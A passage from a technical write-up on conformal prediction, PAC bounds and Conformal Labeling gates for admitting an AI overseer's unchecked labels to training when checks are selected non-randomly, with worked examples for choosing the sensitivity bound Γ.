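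The two guarantees differ because some sets of checks contain unusually few large errors. With 2,000 equally weighted checks, the true coverage of an ordinary 90 percent interval varies between sets with a standard deviation of about 0.7 percentage points. *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift* (2026) derives this variation for known, unequal weights, where it depends mostly on the weights of items beyond the cut-off. In the example with short and long answers, the standard deviation rises to 0.9 points if all the errors beyond the cut-off are in long answers.

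The PAC procedure bounds the distribution of scores directly. Let ℓ(x) and u(x) be the lowest and highest weights, including the factor P(R = 1), so that the true weights average 1 over the checked items. At Γ = 3 and a 20 percent check rate, they are 0.47 and 2.6. For any cut-off t, the share of target items with a score of at most t is at least

G(t) = max{ E[1(S ≤ t) · ℓ(X)], 1 − E[1(S > t) · u(X)] },

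where E is an average over checked items and 1(·) is 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't. The expression on the left gives every score up to t its lowest weight. The one on the right gives every score above t its highest weight and subtracts the result from 1. With a constant check rate, the left-hand expression is the larger only if more than a share 1/(Γ + 1) of checked scores exceed t, so it rarely affects a 90 percent interval. In the running case, the condition G(t) ≥ 0.9 becomes 1 − 2.6p ≥ 0.9, where p is the share of checked errors beyond t. This gives the 3.8 percent again.

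The table compares the half-widths at a 20 percent check rate, before any allowance for sampling error in the PAC procedure.

| Γ | Any item, marginal | Any item, PAC | Unchecked item, marginal | Unchecked item, PAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 | 16.4 |
| 1.5 | 19.2 | 18.0 | 19.9 | 18.3 |
| 2 | 21.0 | 19.1 | 22.1 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 23.3 | 20.7 | 25.1 | 21.3 |
| 5 | 26.0 | 22.6 | 28.5 | 23.3 |
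| 10 | 29.0 | 25.1 | 32.6 | 25.8 |

The developer has to estimate G and subtract an allowance for sampling error. The simplest allowance comes from Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of bounded numbers is likely to stray from its expected value. The allowance is M · √(log(2/δ) / 2n), where n is the number of checks and M is the highest weight any item can have. With 2,000 checks, δ = 5 percent and M = 2.6, it is 0.079, which takes up most of the permitted 10 percent of misses. Only 0.8 percent of checked errors may then lie beyond the cut-off, and the half-width is 26.5 points, wider than under the marginal procedure. With fewer than 1,247 checks, there is no finite interval. If long answers have a check rate of 10 percent, M rises to 5.6 and the minimum rises to 5,785 checks.

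A better allowance therefore matters a great deal. Jin and colleagues use a tighter inequality by Waudby-Smith and Ramdas in their experiments. An exact binomial limit also works when every item has the same check rate. With this limit, 62 of the 2,000 checked errors (3.1 percent) can lie beyond the cut-off in the running case, and the half-width is about 21.6 points. For unchecked answers, 53 can lie beyond it, and the half-width is about 22.2 points, compared with 25.1 for the marginal procedure. At Γ = 3, the smallest usable number of checks for any item is 77, compared with 51 for the marginal procedure.

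Mistakes in the estimated check rates also reduce coverage less under the PAC guarantee than under the marginal one. Coverage falls by at most the average amount by which the lower bounds exceed the true weights or the average amount by which the upper bounds fall short of them, whichever is larger. In the earlier example, misjudging the check rate for long answers cut the marginal guarantee from 90 to 85.6 percent, but it lowers the PAC guarantee only to 88.4 percent.

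Jin and colleagues tested the PAC procedure on the same near-worst-case simulation as the marginal procedure. Because the PAC guarantee concerns individual sets of checks, they looked at the fifth percentile of coverage across 1,000 runs, which was at or just above the target in every setting.

They also ran both procedures on the student data with the outcomes as recorded, using about 4,650 students for calibration and a 90 percent target. They counted the programme's effect on a participant as positive if the student's actual result was above the upper limit for the result without the programme. At Γ = 1, the marginal procedure found a positive effect for 19.6 percent of participants and the PAC procedure for 20.5 percent. The shares fell to 6.8 and 9.7 percent at Γ = 2, and to 3.5 and 7.0 percent at Γ = 3. These figures show that the PAC limits are tighter, but not that the additional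 findings are correct, because no one knows the true effects. The PAC results also varied slightly more from run to run.

### When the bound is sharp

Jin and colleagues prove that, for a fixed score, G cannot be improved if the weight bounds are all we know. They assume that the bounds are exact and that the number of checks grows without limit. Some population with weights inside the bounds then has G as its score distribution, so a smaller cut-off would give that population too little coverage.

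With hidden selection, we know more than the bounds on λ, because we also know from the log how many short and long answers there are, and λ must average 1 over the checked items with the same features. Jin and colleagues work out the worst case under these extra conditions. At every x, the top 1/(Γ + 1) of the checked scores have λ = Γ, and the rest have λ = 1/Γ. G already equals this worst case if no group of items has more than 1/(Γ + 1) of its checked scores beyond the cut-off. In the running example, the limit is 25 percent and the actual share is 3.8 percent, so 20.7 points is the best possible half-width for this score and this assumption.

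G is not always the best possible bound. Suppose, as in the earlier example for labels, that the overseer is confident about 90 percent of answers and doubtful about the rest. Suppose also that, among the checked answers, 1 percent of the confident grades and 41 percent of the doubtful ones are off by more than 20 points. For a half-width of 20 points, G guarantees that the interval covers 85 percent of unchecked grades at Γ = 3. But this figure counts 123 percent of the doubtful grades as misses, when at most 80.3 percent can be. Using that limit raises the guarantee to 89.3 percent. Jin and colleagues describe how to build a procedure on this sharper bound but leave it to later work.

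Sharpness for one score also doesn't rule out tighter intervals from another. If the overseer's stated confidence predicts the size of its errors, dividing each error by its expected size makes intervals shorter for confident grades and longer for doubtful ones, and often reduces their average length. *Conformal Prediction for Causal Effects of Continuous Treatments* (2024) reports that no known method provably gives the tightest possible intervals for potential outcomes.

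### Balancing constraints

Yin and colleagues tighten the marginal procedure instead of replacing it. They rely on the fact that the true weights turn the checked items into a copy of the whole population. For any function g of the recorded features, therefore,

E[g(X) · w(X, Y) | R = 1] = E[g(X)].

If g is 1 for every item, the equation fixes the total weight. If g is 1 for long answers and 0 for short ones, the 500 checked long answers must together represent all 5,000 long ones, however the weight is divided among them. Yin and colleagues add such equations, which they call balancing constraints, to the search for the least favourable weights. With enough functions g, the constraints come close to requiring that λ average 1 at every x, which nobody can impose directly when most combinations of features occur only once.

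In the running case at Γ = 3, fixing the total weight alone moves the cut-off from the 1,961st of 1,999 scores to the 1,924th. The half-width is then about 20.8 points, almost the same as G gives.

One pass through the sorted list no longer finds the answer. For each candidate cut-off, a numerical solver has to find the weights that put the largest possible share at or above it. With binary search, only about 11 candidates need checking for 2,000 scores. The exact guarantee for small samples also no longer follows, because the true weights satisfy the equations on average over many logs but not exactly in any one log. This hardly matters in the running case, since even under the worst selection the average of 2,000 true weights would typically be within about 0.1 of 5.

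Yin and colleagues tested the constraints in their simulation with an 80 percent target, using the estimated treatment rate as the only function g. The balanced intervals were shorter than the ordinary corrected ones at every Γ above 1. Their coverage stayed close to 80 percent up to Γ = 2.5 and did not fall below the target at higher values. To measure the slack in the unbalanced intervals, the researchers shrank them until coverage dropped below 80 percent, which took a reduction of about 10 percent when the noise was constant and 15 percent when it varied. The interval in the running case shrank by a similar proportion, from 23.3 to 20.8 points.

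A loose interval does no harm if the conclusion holds across all of it. A developer who finds plus or minus 23 points acceptable at Γ = 3 doesn't need the tighter version. If 23 points is too wide, it is worth finding out whether the width comes from the data or the procedure.

### Limiting hidden selection on average

*Not all distributional shifts are equal* (Ai and Ren, 2025) computes intervals for the f-sensitivity models, which limit only the average of f(λ). It treats the difference in recorded features between checked and target items separately from the difference in truths. It corrects the difference in features, which is visible in the log, with ordinary weights. For the difference in truths, it assumes only that the average of f(λ) over the checked items is at most ρ at every x, and it raises the coverage target to compensate.

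To see how far the target must rise, suppose that an interval would contain the truth with probability β if hidden selection were absent, and does so with probability z in reality. Reducing every truth to "inside" or "outside" the interval cannot increase the divergence between two distributions, so

β · f(z/β) + (1 − β) · f((1 − z)/(1 − β)) ≤ ρ.

The smallest z that satisfies this is the worst possible coverage. The developer picks the β that makes this worst case equal to 1 − α and runs weighted conformal prediction with β as its target.

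With f(t) = t log t and normal errors, a 90 percent interval for unchecked answers needs a target of 93.7 percent at ρ = 0.01, 95.8 percent at ρ = 0.03 and 99.4 percent at ρ = 0.20. The half-widths are 18.6, 20.3 and 27.8 points, respectively. An average limit such as ρ doesn't always give a narrower interval than Γ. Allowing for the case where 20 percent of all labels are wrong requires either ρ = 0.20 or Γ = 4.75, and at that Γ the PAC procedure gives a half-width of 23.1 points before sampling error, compared with 27.8 points at ρ = 0.20.

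The average limit gives a narrower interval when selection is extreme for only a few items. Suppose 0.2 percent of the checked answers are of a kind that is 20 times as common among the unchecked ones, and λ is the same for all the rest. Γ must then be 20, so the marginal procedure would need 3,600 checks for a finite interval, and the PAC half-width is 28.1 points. But the average of f(λ) is only 0.083, and at that value Ai and Ren's method gives a half-width of 23.2 points.

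Ai and Ren's simulation had 50 features, 2,000 training items, 2,000 test items and a 90 percent coverage target. Outcomes far from the prediction were 1.59 times as common in the target population as in the training data, and other outcomes were 0.96 times as common. This shift is almost exactly the worst case for ρ = 0.01. Ordinary and weighted conformal prediction both covered too little, and expected coverage with perfect weights is about 86 percent. An older robust method by Cauchois and colleagues, which places a single limit on the combined shift in features and outcomes, often gave infinite intervals. Ai and Ren's method had almost exactly 90 percent coverage at the correct ρ and only somewhat more at higher values. Changing f made little difference.

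They then tried four datasets with an 80 percent target:

- **Students.** The outcomes were simulated, and the researchers hid two of the recorded features to create hidden selection.
- **Income.** A model trained on people in New York predicted whether people in South Dakota earned more than $50,000 a year.
- **Headlines.** Data from one study of people's willingness to share COVID-19 headlines served to predict the responses in a replication.
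- **Poverty.** A neural network estimated regional wealth from satellite images.

In all four tests, ordinary and weighted conformal prediction fell short of the 80 percent target, the older robust method covered far more than necessary, and Ai and Ren's intervals came close to the target over a wide range of ρ. Three of the tests used real outcomes in the target population, which makes them more convincing than simulations where researchers choose the selection process. However, the populations in those three differed by place, study or region, not by whether people chose to check an item. The suitable values of ρ also varied, from 0.005 to 0.04 for income and from 0.1 to 0.18 for poverty.

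Errors in the weights can reduce coverage here too, by up to half their average size times a factor that grows with ρ. This factor is 1.25 for a 90 percent target at ρ = 0.01. For logs with many features, Ai and Ren offer a second version that also models how the scores depend on the features. Apart from sampling error, its coverage loss depends on the product of the two models' errors, so the loss is small if either model is accurate.

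### Matching the method to the belief

Γ suits a developer who can put an upper limit on how much more common any kind of error is among the unchecked answers. The marginal procedure works better for a log with few checks. With several hundred or more, the PAC procedure is usually better if its allowance for sampling error is tight, because it gives shorter intervals and a guarantee for the developer's own log. If the developer instead suspects a few extreme cases but can't identify them, Ai and Ren's average limit is more suitable.

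Someone may believe that all but a small share of the unchecked answers resemble the checked ones, but have no idea about the rest. A limit r on the total variation distance, the f-divergence with f(t) = ½|t − 1|, expresses this belief. *When Environments Shift* (2026), a paper on safe planning, gives the worst-case coverage as max(0, β − r). If r is 5 percent, a 90 percent interval needs a target β of 95 percent, and its half-width is 19.6 points. If r is 10 percent or more, no finite interval can guarantee 90 percent coverage.

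The unchecked answers may instead all be slightly harder, so that the overseer's error on each is up to 5 points larger than on a comparable checked answer. Γ is a poor way to express this, because any finite Γ implies that errors of a size that never occurs among checked answers never occur among unchecked ones either. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) shows that adding the maximum size of such a shift to the cut-off accounts for it. In the running case, the cut-off rises from 16.4 points to 21.4, plus an allowance for sampling error.

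A developer with no view on how strong the hidden selection is may still be able to use an instrument, a recorded variable that affects whether an answer gets checked but is unrelated to the truth once the features are known. For example, the instrument could be which of two checkers a scheduling system assigns to an answer. If one checker completes 95 percent of the assigned checks, only 5 percent of the truths in that checker's share are missing, and that share is representative of all the answers. The interval can then reach 90 percent coverage even if every missing truth lies outside it, with a half-width of about 19.4 points if that checker's completed checks show the same normal errors.

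*Distribution-free predictive inference with instrumental variables* (Lee, Dobriban and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2026) defines an identification index, which measures how much of the distribution of truths can be recovered by combining all values of the instrument. The paper proves that if the index is below the target coverage and outcomes have no natural limits, every interval that is valid without further assumptions is infinitely wide on average. Two checkers who complete 10 and 30 percent of their checks can reveal at most 40 percent of the distribution, so a developer with that pipeline still has to assume a bound.

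## Setting the threshold for admitting labels to training

A developer can use a gate, which is a rule that admits only some of the 8,000 unchecked labels to the training set, usually those whose stated confidence is above a threshold. The bounds on hidden selection can help set that threshold once the developer has decided which error rate to limit.

### Which error rate a training set needs

A 90 percent interval covers the truth for 90 percent of all items on average, and the bounds for right-or-wrong labels limit the error rate among all unchecked items. Neither limits the false labelling rate, which is the expected share of wrong labels among those the gate admits, counted as zero if it admits none.

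The error rate among selected items can be much higher than the rate across all items. *Confidence on the Focal* (Jin and Ren, 2024) cites an analysis of drug-discovery data in which prediction sets had a nominal miss rate of 1 percent, but more than 30 percent of the sets that predicted an active compound were wrong. This can happen when most compounds are inactive and easy to classify, because the few compounds predicted to be active then include a large share of the mistakes.

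*Provable Selective Auto-labeling with Reliability Guarantees* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2025) gives an example closer to training data. It tests PAC labelling, in which experts label the uncertain items, a model labels the rest, and the error rate of the whole dataset is limited. With the limit set at 5 percent, 12.9 percent of the labels kept from an image classifier were wrong. The experts' correct labels kept the overall error rate within the limit.

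A student that trains on the admitted labels learns from the errors among them, so the false labelling rate is the rate to limit, though it doesn't determine how well the student will do. *Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) compares two cases in which weak supervisors have the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 in one case and 6 in the other, depending on whether it can represent the supervisors' largest errors. The students in the paper are linear models, but systematic errors that a student can learn are probably worse for other models too than the same number of scattered errors.

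### Conformal Labeling

Huang and colleagues' method, Conformal Labeling, selects which labels to admit to training, with a guarantee on the false labelling rate. It adapts the technique in *Selection by Prediction with Conformal p-values* (2022) for picking promising candidates, such as job applicants or drug molecules. Let n be the number of labels checked, n₀ the number of those found to be wrong, and N the number of unchecked labels.

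1. Give every label an uncertainty score, for example one minus the probability that the model assigned to its answer.
2. Compare each unchecked label with the known wrong ones. If a of these have a lower uncertainty and b have the same, the label's p-value is (a + U(1 + b)) / (n₀ + 1), where U is a random number between 0 and 1 that breaks ties.
3. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest. Find the largest k for which the k-th p-value is at most αk(n + 1) / (N(n₀ + 1)), and admit the k labels with the smallest p-values.

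A small p-value means that few known wrong labels look as reliable as the label being tested. If checkers picked items at random, the score of a wrong unchecked label is equally likely to have any rank among the scores of the known wrong ones, so its p-value has a 5 percent chance of being below 0.05.

The last step is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard way of testing many hypotheses at once, with a correction factor of (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1). Its condition is easier to read when rearranged:

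N · [(n₀ + 1) / (n + 1)] · p₍ₖ₎ / k ≤ α.

The product of the first two factors estimates how many unchecked labels are wrong, about 400 in the running case. Multiplying by the p-value estimates how many of those the gate would admit, and dividing by k gives their share of the admitted labels. Without the correction factor, the rule would allow for all N labels being wrong.

Huang and colleagues prove that the false labelling rate is at most α for any number of checks and any uncertainty score. Given n₀ known wrong labels and N₀ wrong labels among the unchecked, the average share of wrong labels among those admitted is at most

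α · [(n + 1) / (n₀ + 1)] · (N₀ / N).

With random checks, the average of N₀/N is the overseer's error rate, and the average of (n + 1)/(n₀ + 1) is slightly less than the reciprocal of that rate. The two cancel and leave α.

In the experiments, the false labelling rate stayed close to its target. One classifier was wrong on 22.9 percent of all images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs. With a 10 percent target, the gate admitted 72.8 percent of the labels, of which 9.98 percent were wrong. On MATH-L5, a set of 721 hard mathematics problems, the labels were solutions by a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, and the target was 5 percent. Conformal Labeling had a false labelling rate of 4.72 percent, compared with 11.32 percent for SGR, an older method.

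That comparison makes SGR look worse than it is. SGR admitted only 1.16 percent of the labels, about five per run, and it limits a slightly different error measure. Conformal Labeling admitted 51.3 percent, but the model was wrong on only 5.96 percent of the problems to begin with. Conformal Labeling therefore discarded about half of the labels to lower the error rate by about a fifth, which suggests that the uncertainty score poorly separated right solutions from wrong ones.

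The guarantee requires checkers to choose the calibration items at random from the same pool as the rest. Huang and colleagues also tested the gate when the pools differ, calibrating it on ordinary ImageNet photographs and applying it to photographs with altered brightness. At the strongest alteration, the classifier's error rate rose from 26.7 to 47.3 percent, but the false labelling rate was only 5.6 percent against a 5 percent target. Across all five levels of alteration, the false labelling rate never exceeded 5.9 percent with the 5 percent target or 11.8 percent with a 10 percent target.

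We can infer little about hidden selection from this result. If wrong labels on altered photographs had looked as reliable as wrong labels on ordinary ones, the false labelling rate at the strongest alteration would have been about 8.8 percent. The actual rate was lower, probably because the classifier was less confident about the altered photographs, so the gate rejected more of their wrong labels. Under hidden selection, lower recorded confidence would not flag the wrong labels in this way.

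### What hidden selection breaks

Suppose wrong labels are less likely to be checked than right ones, but a wrong label's chance of being checked doesn't depend on the overseer's confidence. The known wrong labels are still a random sample of all wrong labels, so the p-values remain valid. But the correction factor is now wrong, because it uses the error rate among checked labels, m, instead of the rate among unchecked labels, u. The two rates no longer cancel, so the limit on the false labelling rate becomes α · u/m.

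*Conformal Selection under Prevalence Shift* (Choi, 2026) proves this result for the same procedure in drug screening, where historical data may contain too many successful molecules. For large samples, the upper limit is the smaller of u and α · u/m, and no tighter limit holds for every score. If 20 percent of the historical molecules and 80 percent of the new ones are failures, a rate set at 10 percent can reach 40 percent. The rate was 39.9 percent in one simulation with these proportions and 39.0 percent in a test on about 7,000 real molecules.

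Choi doesn't use a selection bound, but the marginal sensitivity model gives one. If the check rate is the same for all items, u is at most Γm, so the false labelling rate can reach Γα. No published paper appears to combine the two results.

The table breaks down the running case by the overseer's stated confidence. The check rate is 20 percent at every confidence level, and each row includes all the labels in the rows above it.

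| Lowest confidence admitted | Unchecked labels admitted | Checked labels in the same range | Wrong among those checked | Highest error rate among the admitted at Γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | 3,200 | 800 | 4 (0.5%) | 1.5% |
| 95 | 5,200 | 1,300 | 12 (0.9%) | 2.8% |
| 90 | 6,400 | 1,600 | 24 (1.5%) | 4.5% |
| 80 | 7,200 | 1,800 | 50 (2.8%) | 8.3% |
| no limit | 8,000 | 2,000 | 100 (5%) | 15% |

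With a 5 percent target, Conformal Labeling admits about 7,980 of the 8,000 labels. If checkers find only 7.7 percent of the wrong labels, which Γ = 3 allows, almost 15 percent of the admitted labels are wrong.

The gate can fail completely when checkers mostly see easy items. If they find no wrong labels, there is nothing to compare the unchecked labels with, and the p-values are random numbers. The rule still admits every label once α(n + 1) reaches 1, which takes only 19 checks without an error at a 5 percent target.

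If complaints or unlogged doubts lead checkers to find too many errors instead, u is below m and the false labelling rate stays below its target, as Choi also proves.

### Repairing the correction factor

The rule uses an estimate of how many unchecked labels are wrong. Hidden selection makes that estimate, 400, unreliable, so each repair replaces it with a number large enough to cover the true count.

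The most cautious option is to drop the correction factor and allow for all 8,000 labels being wrong, which avoids having to estimate the error rate. But 4 of the 100 known wrong labels have a confidence of at least 99, so the estimated number of wrong labels among the 3,200 with that confidence is 4 percent of 8,000, or 320. That is 10 percent of the 3,200, twice the target, and every lower threshold gives a worse figure, so the gate admits almost no labels.

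Huang and colleagues' experiments also show that the gate admits fewer right labels without the correction. For one small model on MATH-L5, it admitted 78.4 percent of the right labels with the correction and 0.08 percent without it. The loss was smaller for a less accurate overseer, an ImageNet classifier that was wrong on 22.9 percent of the images. There, the gate admitted 84.9 percent with the correction and 44.0 percent without it.

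Choi explains part of this loss. With n₀ known wrong labels, a label that looks more reliable than all of them has a p-value of 1/(n₀ + 1) when the method doesn't break ties at random. With 100 known wrong labels and no correction, the rule must admit either at least 1,585 labels or none. A developer who wants to admit a small, very reliable subset therefore needs many known wrong labels, not just many checks.

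A less conservative repair uses the highest error rate that Γ allows. At Γ = 3 this is 15 percent, or 1,200 wrong labels instead of 400. Tripling the estimate is equivalent to running Conformal Labeling unchanged with a target of α/Γ, here 1.67 percent. The two repairs differ for an inaccurate overseer, because the error rate's upper limit is then below Γm. In the earlier example, where the overseer was wrong on 30 percent of the checked labels, the limit was 76.7 percent, so dividing the target by 2.56 would be enough.

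The next table shows the downside of using α/Γ in the running case. The last column gives how many of the roughly 7,600 right labels the gate would reject if there were no hidden selection.

| Γ | Target given to the method | Labels admitted | Right labels rejected needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 7,980 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 3.33% | 7,380 | 460 |
| 2 | 2.5% | 6,980 | 790 |
| 3 | 1.67% | 6,490 | 1,220 |
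| 5 | 1% | 5,320 | 2,330 |

These losses are moderate because the overseer's confidence is informative in this example. Γ = 2 requires lowering a 5 percent target to 2.5 percent. In Huang and colleagues' results on MATH-L5, that change reduced the share of right labels admitted from 78.4 to 27.2 percent for one model and from 97.9 to 69.3 percent for another.

A better uncertainty score more than made up for the first loss. When the researchers sampled several solutions to each problem and measured how often the final answers agreed, the gate admitted 95.4 percent of the correct labels at the 2.5 percent target. Some of the gain came from majority answers being more accurate than single ones. A developer who has to assume a large Γ may keep more labels by improving the score than by adding checks of the same kind.

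We can also estimate the number of wrong labels from the unchecked items themselves. In the running case, half of the known wrong labels have a confidence below 80. If the same is true of the wrong labels among the unchecked items, at most about 1,600 of those items can be wrong, whatever the value of Γ, because only 800 of them have a confidence below 80. The statistician John Storey proposed this kind of estimate for multiple testing. With this estimate, the gate would admit about 5,800 labels.

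In Choi's simulation with a 10 percent target, Storey's estimate reduced the rate of false selections from 39.9 to 8.8 percent. The gate selected 58.5 percent of the good candidates, compared with 51.2 percent without correction. Γ seems unnecessary here only because of the assumption that checkers find confident errors as often as doubtful ones.

### When confident errors are harder to find

That assumption is doubtful for an overseer. A checker who looks at labels that seem suspicious will tend to miss errors that the overseer states with confidence, which are the errors that pass a gate.

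Suppose that in the running case, wrong labels with a confidence of 90 or more are three times as common among the unchecked items as among the checked ones, while less confident errors are equally common in both groups. The unchecked items then contain 592 wrong labels, or 7.4 percent, which is not much higher than the 5 percent among checked labels. But the 6,400 most confident labels contain 288 of those errors, where we would expect only 96 from the checked labels.

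Even a developer who knew that the error rate among all unchecked items was 7.4 percent could not rely on that figure to repair the correction factor, because knowing it isn't enough to control the error rate among the admitted items. The rule would admit about 7,400 labels, of which 6 percent would be wrong.

The selection bound has to apply inside the admitted region. Among items with features x, the error rate of the unchecked labels is at most Γm(x). Averaging over the unchecked items that the gate would admit, a region A, gives

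false labelling rate ≤ Γ · m_A,

where m_A is the error rate of the checked labels in A, with each one weighted by (1 − e(x))/e(x) so that together they have the features of the unchecked labels in A. The gate is safe if m_A is at most α/Γ. For a 5 percent limit and Γ = 3, that is 1.67 percent. In the running case, a threshold of 90 meets the condition and a threshold of 80 does not. The result follows directly from the limit on the unchecked error rate, and the bounds of Rambachan and colleagues on the performance of a fixed rule imply it too.

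The weights can change the decision to admit a region's labels. Suppose a region contains 1,000 checked short answers, 10 of them with wrong labels, and 100 checked long answers, 6 of them wrong. The raw error rate is 1.45 percent, which is below the 1.67 percent threshold. If people check 30 percent of short answers and 10 percent of long ones, each checked short answer represents 2⅓ unchecked ones and each checked long answer represents 9. The weighted error rate is then 2.4 percent, so at Γ = 3 up to 7.2 percent of the admitted labels could be wrong.

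For a uniform check rate, running Conformal Labeling at α/Γ meets this condition and has a guarantee for any number of checks. Choi proves that if no score is more than κ times as common among the new failures as among the known ones, the limit on the false selection rate rises by at most a factor of κ. For an overseer's labels, κ is the largest value of u(x)/m(x), divided by u/m. Since u(x)/m(x) is at most Γ, the product of κ and the earlier factor u/m is also at most Γ. In the example with confident errors, the two factors are 2.03 and 1.48, and their product is 3. The target of α/Γ therefore accounts for both kinds of selection, although neither Choi nor Huang and colleagues state this.

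When check rates differ, the p-values need weights too. *Model-free selective inference under covariate shift via weighted conformal p-values* (2023) develops weighted p-values for selection on known features. If there are only a few types of answer, running the gate separately for each is simpler, as Huang and colleagues do in an extension for subgroups. Both approaches still need Γ. *Multiply Robust Conformal Risk Control with Coarsened Data* (Paul, Kuchibhotla and Tchetgen Tchetgen, 2025) also covers only truths that are missing at random, and notes that other cases require further restrictions or a sensitivity parameter.

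Choi's experiment on real molecules shows how much the other repairs depend on confident errors being as easy to find as doubtful ones. The task was to select highly soluble compounds with a false selection rate of at most 10 percent. When the known failures were a random sample of all failures, the rate was 4.0 percent without a correction factor and 6.6 percent with Storey's estimate. The rates rose to 20.6 and 35.6 percent when Choi over-sampled failures with a particular chemical property, which made the known failures less representative of those in the new pool.

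Dropping the correction factor still gives considerable protection when errors are rare. In the running case, it has the same effect as dividing the target by about 20, so it would cover any Γ up to about 20. But the gate would then admit no labels, so this would be of little use to the developer.

No finite Γ covers a kind of confident error that never appears among the checks. Choi constructs an example with 999 known failures and 2,000 new candidates, 80 percent of which are failures. If 1.5 percent of the new failures score higher than all the known ones, the false selection rate is at least 82 percent, although the nominal rate is 10 percent. This is a worst case, because all the good candidates have the lowest possible score, but it shows that a couple of dozen confident errors of an unfamiliar kind can make up most of a small selection.

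### A threshold for one particular log

The false labelling rate is an average over many logs, but most developers have only one, and the share of wrong labels in that log can exceed the target. In Huang and colleagues' tests with 1,000 checks and a 10 percent target, the actual share exceeded 10 percent in 48 percent of the runs, but it was below 11.4 percent in nine runs out of ten. With only 10 checks, it was below 21.4 percent in nine runs out of ten.

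A developer who wants more certainty can replace m_A with an upper confidence limit. In the running case, the strictest threshold, 99, has 4 wrong labels in 800 checks. The 95 percent upper limit is 1.14 percent, and multiplying by 3 gives 3.4 percent. The same calculation gives 4.5 percent at a threshold of 95 and 6.3 percent at 90. The developer would choose a threshold of 95 and admit 5,200 labels, about 1,300 fewer than under a guarantee that holds on average.

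Trying several thresholds and keeping the loosest one that passes could undo this protection. To preserve it, the developer can fix the list of thresholds before seeing the checks, test them from strictest to loosest, and stop at the first failure. The chance of choosing a threshold that is too loose is then still at most 5 percent, provided that Γ is large enough and the labels come from the same batch as the checks.

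Lin and Fogarty (2025), in *Simultaneous Inference for False Discovery Proportions under Sensitivity Models for Observational Studies*, give researchers more freedom to choose outcomes after seeing the data. They study cases where one treatment may affect many outcomes, such as the long-term effects of childhood abuse. Their method limits the share of false findings in every subset of outcomes at once, so for a given Γ the limit is valid whichever subset a researcher chooses. They also find that a claim about a group of outcomes, such as that at least half show a real effect, can withstand more hidden bias than a claim about any one outcome.

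A version of Lin and Fogarty's method for overseers would let a developer choose which labels to admit after exploring the log, but the method would need considerable adaptation. It deals with a modest number of outcomes, each with data on many people, whereas a gate deals with thousands of labels, each with one unknown truth. Their version of the marginal sensitivity model bounds the odds ratio by the square root of Γ, so their Γ = 9 corresponds to Γ = 3 here.

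## Choosing the selection bound and reporting the breaking point

Every bound, interval and threshold so far depends on a value of Γ that a developer can't determine from the log. The developer can defend a value with information about how the labels came to be checked. It is best to choose that value before computing any results, because it is tempting to pick one that gives a convenient answer. Alternatively, the developer can report how large Γ would have to be before a conclusion fails, and readers can judge whether selection could be that strong.

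### Benchmarking by omission

Yin and colleagues use the recorded features as a yardstick. Γ limits how far knowing the truth could move the odds of a check, and the log shows how far knowing a recorded feature does move them. The method has four steps:

1. Fit a model of the check rate to all the features.
2. Leave out one feature and fit the model again.
3. For each item, divide the odds of a check under the first model by the odds under the second. If the result is below 1, take its reciprocal.
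4. Repeat this for every feature and look at how the ratios are distributed.

Yin and colleagues applied this to a US health survey to study whether eating a lot of fish raises blood mercury levels. They compared people who had eaten more than 12 servings of fish in the previous month with people who had eaten at most one. The two groups totaled 1,107 people, with eight recorded features for each person. From the ratios, they judged that values of Γ from 1 to 3 were plausible. Using 80 percent intervals, they found fairly strong evidence up to Γ = 2 that eating a lot of fish raised some people's mercury levels.

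In the earlier example with short and long answers, people check 30 percent of the short ones, 10 percent of the long ones and 20 percent overall. Leaving out length changes the odds of a check by a factor of 1.71 for short answers and 2.25 for long ones. A developer who assumes that no unlogged signal affects checking more than length does could set the bound on Γ at 2.25. That bound is too large to show that at most 10 percent of all the labels are wrong, because the weighted error rate is already 8 percent and the conclusion fails at Γ = 1.29.

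The yardstick can be too strict. If the log left out length, the developer would estimate an error rate of 5 percent for the unchecked labels, while weighting by length gives 8.75 percent. Leaving out length therefore causes hidden selection with a strength of 8.75 / 5 = 1.75. This is lower than the yardstick's 2.25 because length is only partly related to error. Yin and colleagues also warn that their yardstick may be conservative.

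It can also be far too lenient, because we can't tell from the log whether unlogged signals are weaker than logged ones. In the simplest version of the running case, the check rate is 20 percent whatever the features, so every ratio is 1. Yet the four possible worlds behind that log require values of Γ from 1 to 4.75. Checkers who choose items by reading the answers probably respond to much that no recorded feature captures.

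Some features, such as stated confidence, may reveal very little. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for models that check citations, reports that two models gave a median confidence of 0.95 whether their verdict was right or wrong. Leaving out a feature that hardly varies would barely change the estimated check rate, so a developer might wrongly conclude that doubt has no effect on checking. Overlapping features cause a similar problem. If the log has both the number of words and the number of sentences, leaving out one changes little because the other carries much the same information, so the developer should leave out both at once.

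### Calculating Γ from check rates

A developer who can guess how often wrong and right labels get checked can calculate Γ directly. Suppose 10 percent of the labels are wrong, and checks fall on 60 percent of the wrong labels and 10 percent of the right ones. The overall check rate is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 15 percent, so the overall odds of a check are 0.176. The odds for a wrong label are 1.5, which is 8.5 times the overall odds. The odds for a right label are 0.111, which is lower than the overall odds by a factor of 1.6. Γ has to cover the larger factor, so it is 8.5. In this example, 40 percent of the checked labels are wrong, compared with 4.7 percent of the unchecked ones.

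Studies of model verifiers provide realistic check rates for this calculation. A verifier reads a question and a proposed answer, then accepts or rejects the answer. Suppose the overseer's labels are answers to questions, people check exactly the labels that a verifier rejects, and nobody logs the verdicts. Then the share of wrong labels that people check is the share of wrong answers that the verifier rejects.

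In *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026), Choi, Kuai and colleagues tested models as verifiers of each other's answers to multiple-choice questions. On MMMU-Pro, a benchmark whose questions include images, GPT-5.5 accepted 84.4 percent of the right answers and 40.2 percent of the wrong ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on verifiers, cites a language model that accepted 33.6 percent of wrong answers and rejected 16.2 percent of right ones on the MATH-500 mathematics problems. It also cites AceMath-7B-RM, a model trained to score mathematical answers, which accepted 2.0 percent of wrong answers but rejected 39.2 percent of right ones. None of these studies calculates Γ, but the values below follow from their figures.

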